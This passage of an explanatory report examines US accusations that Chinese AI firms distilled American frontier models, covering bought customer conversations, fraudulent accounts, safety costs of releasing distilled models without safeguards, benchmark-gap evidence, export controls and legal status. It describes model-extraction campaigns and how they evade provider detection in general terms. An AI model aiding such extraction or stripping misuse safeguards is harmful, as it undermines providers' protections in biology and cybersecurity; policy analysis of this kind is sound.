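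Attackers can also buy conversations from third parties, a source that Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as harder to stop than direct attacks. These conversations come from real customers, so the provider may never see a suspicious request. Anthropic has urged other developers to build similar defences because attackers can otherwise move to whichever good model is least protected. It says that it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of attackers' paid traffic, and that a provider that does nothing keeps those customers.

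### How serious the harm is

Providers say distillation is dangerous, as well as commercially harmful, mainly because distilled models can be released with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says that companies have used distillation to build models close to the best available and released them without comparable protection against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. It accuses Zhipu, for example, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, adds that Chinese security agencies already use models from DeepSeek and other developers for surveillance and military purposes. This does not show that distillation made the models more useful to the Chinese state.

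The argument about safeguards would apply equally to a capable model that a company trained entirely on its own data and released without protection. How much distillation adds to the danger depends on how much sooner it makes such models available, and estimates of that are largely guesswork. The NSA, CISA and FBI cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns when they call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy. But a company can send many queries and still get most of its progress from its own research. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

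SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates from a chart that the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about nine by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

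Most of the narrowing came before or around late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns, and the lead widened during much of the following year. Distillation therefore doesn't easily explain why the gap narrowed, though there may have been earlier, unreported distillation, and the gap might have grown even more without distillation. Distillation is more likely to have had a large effect on Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering advances and warns that benchmark scores can't separate these from the benefits of distillation.

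Anthropic argues that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that export controls don't work, when much of that progress depends on American models. It also says that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. Both claims are plausible, but they make it hard to test whether the controls work, because Anthropic could attribute slow Chinese progress to the controls and fast progress to copying.

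### Whether distillation is legitimate

Almost everyone in the dispute, including the agencies and Anthropic, accepts that distillation is an ordinary and useful technique. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models. The parties disagree about how to stop unauthorised copying without restricting legitimate distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate development with unauthorised data collection, and to address unlawful extraction through specific legal and commercial measures instead of broad restrictions. In August, Meta released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training.

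These companies also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of all kinds, and Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download. But they draw the same distinction that SCSP considers most important, whether the developer had permission.

Whether distillation is permitted is clearer under a provider's terms of service than under the law. Distillation often breaks those terms, but if every breach counted as theft, the concept of theft would have no limit. LawAI, an institute that studies AI regulation, thinks the attacks that providers describe are very unlikely to support a successful claim for theft of trade secrets. It considers it a more serious legal question whether the attackers used false identities or got around access limits, which could support a civil or criminal claim under American computer-misuse law.

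On this view, evidence of fraudulent accounts matters more than the number of exchanges. A customer who openly paid for a million answers and trained a model on them would have broken a contract, while one who used thousands of invented identities might have committed a crime. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would also give the accused companies a chance to challenge the providers' records, which they don't get when the accusations appear in government warnings and company posts.

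The Chinese government has treated the accusations as a trade dispute as much as a question of copying. According to Martindale, it warned in September that it would take "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.
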